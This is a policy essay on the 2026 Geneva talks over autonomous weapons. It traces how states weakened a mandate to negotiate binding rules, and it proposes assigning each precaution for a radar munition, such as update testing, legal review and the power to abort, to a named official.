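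The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November and had to decide what to do with the draft elements. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) shows that support had grown since September 2025, when Brazil spoke for 42 countries ready to negotiate from them. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

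**Russia** regards existing law as sufficient. At the preparatory meeting, it called human control important for compliance with the law but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods of control. It also sees advantages for civilians in these weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the **United States** favoured voluntary norms. **China** supported developing rules within the convention and wanted a mandate that every party could accept. It did not ask for a binding treaty at the preparatory meeting.

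European states were divided. Austria, Belgium and Ireland joined Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama in leading the push for a binding protocol. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that these seven wanted to finish it within a year. Britain put more weight on preserving consensus and on a mandate with broad support. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

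*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a newsletter that favours a treaty, describes how the mandate was weakened. Early in the week a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night the protocol had become an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning, a new proposal still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

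The conference ended on 21 November. The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be legally binding. Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The difference between "negotiate" and "elaborate" would matter little if the group produced a good text and everyone agreed to make it a protocol, but Russia and the United States can each prevent that, and they have shown how much they are willing to delete. Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules must seek them elsewhere. Governments did so for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but several major military powers stayed outside those treaties. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could still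 give its members' commanders and designers firm duties and include the rules that negotiators removed in September.

### Giving each precaution an owner

An army can assign the work before 2028. The December draft called for a means of deactivating the weapon "in a timely manner" or a mechanism by which it disables itself. A state could satisfy that provision on paper without assigning anyone to make sure that an operator could stop the radar munition.

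The supply contract could require the munition to alert its operator at least 15 seconds before impact and to act on an abort signal within two seconds. A standing order could forbid launch unless the operator has tested the link or the commander has approved the mission as lawful without supervision. The attack order could name the operator and a deputy, and authorise the operator to abort without asking anyone. A treaty could oblige states to adopt these measures wherever intervention is feasible and would reduce the danger to civilians. If the munition then hit a bus because the abort signal took six seconds, investigators would know whom to question about the delay.

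The drafter should name a post rather than an organisation, because a duty on "the ministry" lets each official assume that another will act. The text should also state what event starts the duty, what evidence shows that the person has done it, and what must not happen until they have. The last of these matters most under time pressure, because an official who must sign before anyone can install an update is much harder to bypass than one who "should be consulted".

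For the radar munition, the assignments might look like this:

| Precaution | Owner | Terms to write down | Instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the permitted targets and acceptable errors | Requirements officer at the ministry | Target types, conditions of use, maximum error rate in each condition | Contract |
| Disclose faults | The supplier's chief engineer | Report every failed test before delivery and every later discovery within a day | Contract |
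| Test each update | Head of the state's test unit | No installation without that person's signature; no changes during a mission | Contract and standing order |
| Review new and modified weapons | Head of the legal review office | Which changes reopen the review; who sends the conditions to units | National regulation |
| Check what else matches the target profile | Intelligence officer | Date of the survey and the hour at which it expires | Attack order |
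| Limit the area, duration and strikes | Commander who approves the attack | Figures for each limit, the reasons, and when approval lapses | Attack order |
| Stop the attack | Operator, with a named deputy | Power to abort alone; instructions for a lost link | Attack order |
| Preserve evidence and investigate | Officer outside the unit's chain of command | Power to secure the logs and ground all munitions with the same software | Standing order |

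Drafters should not assign a task and the check on it to the same person. An engineer who wants to deliver an update on Friday is badly placed to decide whether it has passed its tests. Drafters should also not give a duty to someone who lacks the means to perform it. If an order requires the operator to check every proposed target, it has to limit how many munitions that operator supervises.

A treaty can require each state to appoint a test officer for its army, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to designate a national authority. The Geneva group could include this requirement in its new instrument and restore the deleted provision on reviewing modified weapons. Even if the text were non-binding, parliaments and allies could then ask a government who holds the post.

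Some precautions will still not be assigned to anyone, especially when an enemy does something that no drafter expected. Orders should therefore make the commander who approves the attack responsible for any unassigned precaution, and bar that commander from authorising activation until someone has carried it out or established that it is not feasible. Without this rule, the precaution tends to be left to the operator, who may discover that it is missing only after the munition has begun its dive.
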